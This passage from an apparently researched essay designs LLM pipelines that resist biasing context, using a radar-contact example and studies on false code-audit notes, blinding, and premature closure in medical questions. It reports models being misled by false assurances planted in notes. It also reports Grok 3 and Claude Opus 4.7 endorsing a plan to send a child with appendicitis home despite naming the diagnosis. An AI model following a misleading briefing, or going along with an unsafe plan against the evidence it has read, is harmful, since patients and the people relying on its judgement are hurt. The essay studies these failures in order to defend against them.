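2. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line of code that decides it.
3. The auditing call receives the function and the notes, with unclear claims marked as unconfirmed. The refuted claims appear in a list of their own, under a heading that tells the model not to rely on them.

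They chose this method on one set of functions, fixed their hypotheses, and then ran it once on 300 new pairs. DeepSeek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54 to 66 per cent. It gained 23 correct verdicts and lost six, a split that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). It disputed a note in 114 of 141 answers, up from 56. Qwen-plus improved only from 78 to 84 per cent, gaining 15 correct verdicts and losing seven, which could be chance (p = 0.13). It disputed the notes no more often than before.

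Showing the refuted claims seems important. On the set used to choose a method, silently removing them raised DeepSeek-chat's detection rate by 6 points, while listing them as contradicted raised it by 13.

The method doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short. It can also reject true warnings, as DeepSeek-chat often did when asked to check them. In the final test, its accuracy with true notes did not change, but that figure combines vulnerable and fixed functions, so a gain on one group could hide a loss on the other. With true notes, Qwen-plus's detection rate for vulnerable functions fell by 5 percentage points, though this may be chance.

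For the radar contact, such a check could refute "hostile and descending", but someone would still have to act on the result, which was the difficulty with late checks in agent chains. Checking claims offers little protection against a bare "hostile", because the check would return "unclear".

### Reading the evidence before the briefing

Forensic science addresses this problem with a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing anything from the suspect. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure limits how far the examiner may later change this first analysis, and the examiner must document every change.

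The FBI moved towards this approach partly because it had wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, by matching his fingerprint to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an official finding that circular reasoning had played a role, meaning that the suspect's print influenced how examiners read the print from the scene. An expanded version of the procedure covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts using it start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, so a pathologist examines the body before hearing the rest of the case.

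People can't always work this way. *Decision-making at the crime scene* objects that it is unclear how investigators could apply the expanded procedure at a real scene. The procedure is much easier to apply with a language model, because software controls exactly what each call contains, and a fresh call includes nothing from the last one.

Christian and Mazor's study is the closest trial with language models. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B the answer that a fresh copy of the model had produced without seeing the person's race or gender, and both models mostly adopted it. Their final answers were closer to the blind ones than they were with any instruction, and no demographic group had a significant advantage. Blinding within a single conversation did not work. When the model saw the original case, then a version with race and gender removed and a request to consider only that version,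 its answers were further from the blind ones than with no remedy.

The trial also suggests two rules for building such a system. First, software should remove the briefing, because the models did not do so reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, they consulted a fresh copy in only 24 to 30 per cent of cases, and Qwen's messages to the copy usually included a gendered pronoun. Second, the briefed model should not make the final decision. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 followed its blind copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not.

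Liu and Gao's results support the same conclusion. In one variant, the model audited each function and recorded a verdict without notes, then saw the notes and could revise that verdict. This made true notes slightly more useful but recovered only about 5 points when the notes gave false assurances.

### Putting the context back

Withholding the briefing has an obvious cost. Race and gender should not affect a loan, so the blind answer is the right one, but a hostile label from a good source is real evidence. The solution is to withhold the label from the reader and then include it in the calculation:

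final odds = base-rate odds × the label's ratio × the log's ratio = 1/9 × 9 × 2 = 2 to 1

The answer is the same 67 per cent as before, but now "hostile" can't change the 2.

Ordinary software should do the multiplication. In a later part of Jhang's study, four models received problems that included all the necessary probabilities. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points when they answered directly, 0.8 when they worked through the arithmetic and 10.5 when they gave five weighted estimates. But in another part, a fixed three-line format for the starting belief, the shift and the final estimate raised GPT-4o-mini's error from 16 to 25 points. A line of code avoids both problems, though it can't correct a bad estimate of the ratios.

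The reader should still get facts about how the evidence is produced, such as the fact that airline crews are monitoring the emergency channel. The software therefore has to split the briefing, putting "this contact is hostile" into the prior and giving "attackers sometimes copy an airliner's climb" to the reader. The second statement could also sway the reader, so it is worth running the reader with and without it and keeping both results.

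Withholding the briefing is harder when an agent gathers its own evidence, because the agent needs the briefing to decide where to search. One model call can use the briefing to choose the searches, and a separate call can read the results without the briefing in its context.

### Room for "undetermined"

A blind reader may still give a verdict when the evidence does not support one. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) measured this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They took 250 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and removed the correct option from each. One prompt told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate, and a second put more emphasis on abstaining when uncertain.

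| Model | Chose a wrong option, basic prompt | Chose a wrong option, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

Grok 3 improved most but also became less accurate on questions that still had a correct option. The other four models lost an average of only one point on such questions across this set and a similar one. An instruction can therefore help, though the average was still nearly half with it.

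Picking the closest remaining option is a slightly different fault from overreading ambiguous evidence, since the patient's symptoms may point clearly to a diagnosis that is no longer on the list. A test with 861 realistic health conversations is more relevant to ambiguous evidence. When important details were missing, the models gave an unjustified answer 73 to 96 per cent of the time if nothing suggested danger, and 5 to 36 per cent of the time if the case sounded urgent. The models seem much more likely to hold back when they detect danger than when they only lack information.

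A briefing can also make a model act against its own reading. In one case, models were asked to write notes sending a child with strong signs of appendicitis home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan under both prompts, even though the responses sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Handler and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. An "undetermined" option would not help when a model reads the evidence correctly but follows the instruction anyway.

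It is safer to let software decide when a case is undetermined, using the final probability and the cost of each error. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 9, and having a person settle the case costs 0.3. If p is the probability that the contact is hostile, clearing it costs 9p on average and reporting it costs 1 − p. The system should therefore:

- clear the contact if 9p is below 0.3, meaning p is under about 3 per cent
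- report it if 1 − p is below 0.3, meaning p is over 70 per cent
- refer it to a person otherwise.

The contact goes to a person for review whether the model's estimate is 18 or 67 per cent. If the model had misread the silence and given it a likelihood ratio of 6, its estimate would have been 86 per cent, and the contact would have been reported with no human check.

### A pipeline for the radar contact

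These parts can be combined into a single system. The contact is again 25 nautical miles out and has left two calls unanswered.

| Step | What happens to the contact | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Split the briefing | Software removes "hostile" and any F-14 tag from the reader's input, and keeps facts about how crews use the radio | Reasoned |
| Blind description | A fresh call describes the track and the radio log | Partly tested: blind calls worked for Christian and Mazor, but on race, gender and disputes |
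| Claim check | Another call compares each statement in the description and the briefing with the log | Tested on code: a clear gain for one of Liu and Gao's two models |
| Likelihood ratio | The blind reader estimates how often attackers and airliners would produce this log: 60% and 30%, a ratio of 2 | Reasoned |
| Separate prior | Software combines the base rate (1 to 9) with the label's ratio (9), and records the label's source and date | Rule proved, inputs uncertain |
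| Reversed briefing | Two more calls read the log, one with "hostile" and one with "airliner" | Tested as a measurement, not as a safeguard |
| Decision | The odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, so the contact goes to a person | Reasoned |
| Human review | The officer sees the log before the label | Used in forensic work, not tested here |

The ratio is the least reliable number in the system. A blind reader still has assumptions from its training, and a prompt about a warship may suggest danger even without a label. The best correction is to compare the reader's estimates with archived tracks that investigators later identified. The reader should also give one ratio for the whole log, because a busy crew that misses the first call will probably miss the second. Counting each missed call as a separate factor of 2 would turn one piece of evidence into a ratio of 4.

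The record for the prior needs to include the source, the date and the evidence the source had seen. The software can then set the label's ratio to 1 if the analyst relied on the same two unanswered calls, or if headquarters withdraws the label. It should also give an old label less weight, based on how often such labels go out of date. The database entry for the school in Minab would have looked much less convincing if its age had been shown beside it.

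The reversed-briefing check doesn't change the ratio, which still comes from the blind reader. If the two extra calls give ratios of 6 and 0.5 while repeated blind calls stay near 2, a label can easily distort how this log is read. The system should then refer the contact whatever the contact's final probability, because officers who have heard the label may misread the log in the same way. If all the calls give about 2, the label has had no visible effect on how this log is read.

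The officer needs the same protection as the model. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a suspect's face with three possible matches. They judged a face more similar if they had been told that the software scored it higher, although the scores were random. None of the candidates was the suspect, but 74 per cent of participants picked one. The officer should therefore read the track and the log first and write down an estimate, then see the model's ratio, and only then see the label with its source and date. If the officer has already heard the label on the ship's circuit, a second officer would have to make the first reading.

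These safeguards take at least five calls instead of one, though most can run at the same time. The officer's attention is harder to increase. If contacts arrive faster than people can examine them, the penalty for a referral should be higher than 0.3. At a penalty of 0.6, the system would refer only contacts rated between about 7 and 40 per cent, and it would report the contact rated at 67 per cent without anyone checking the log.
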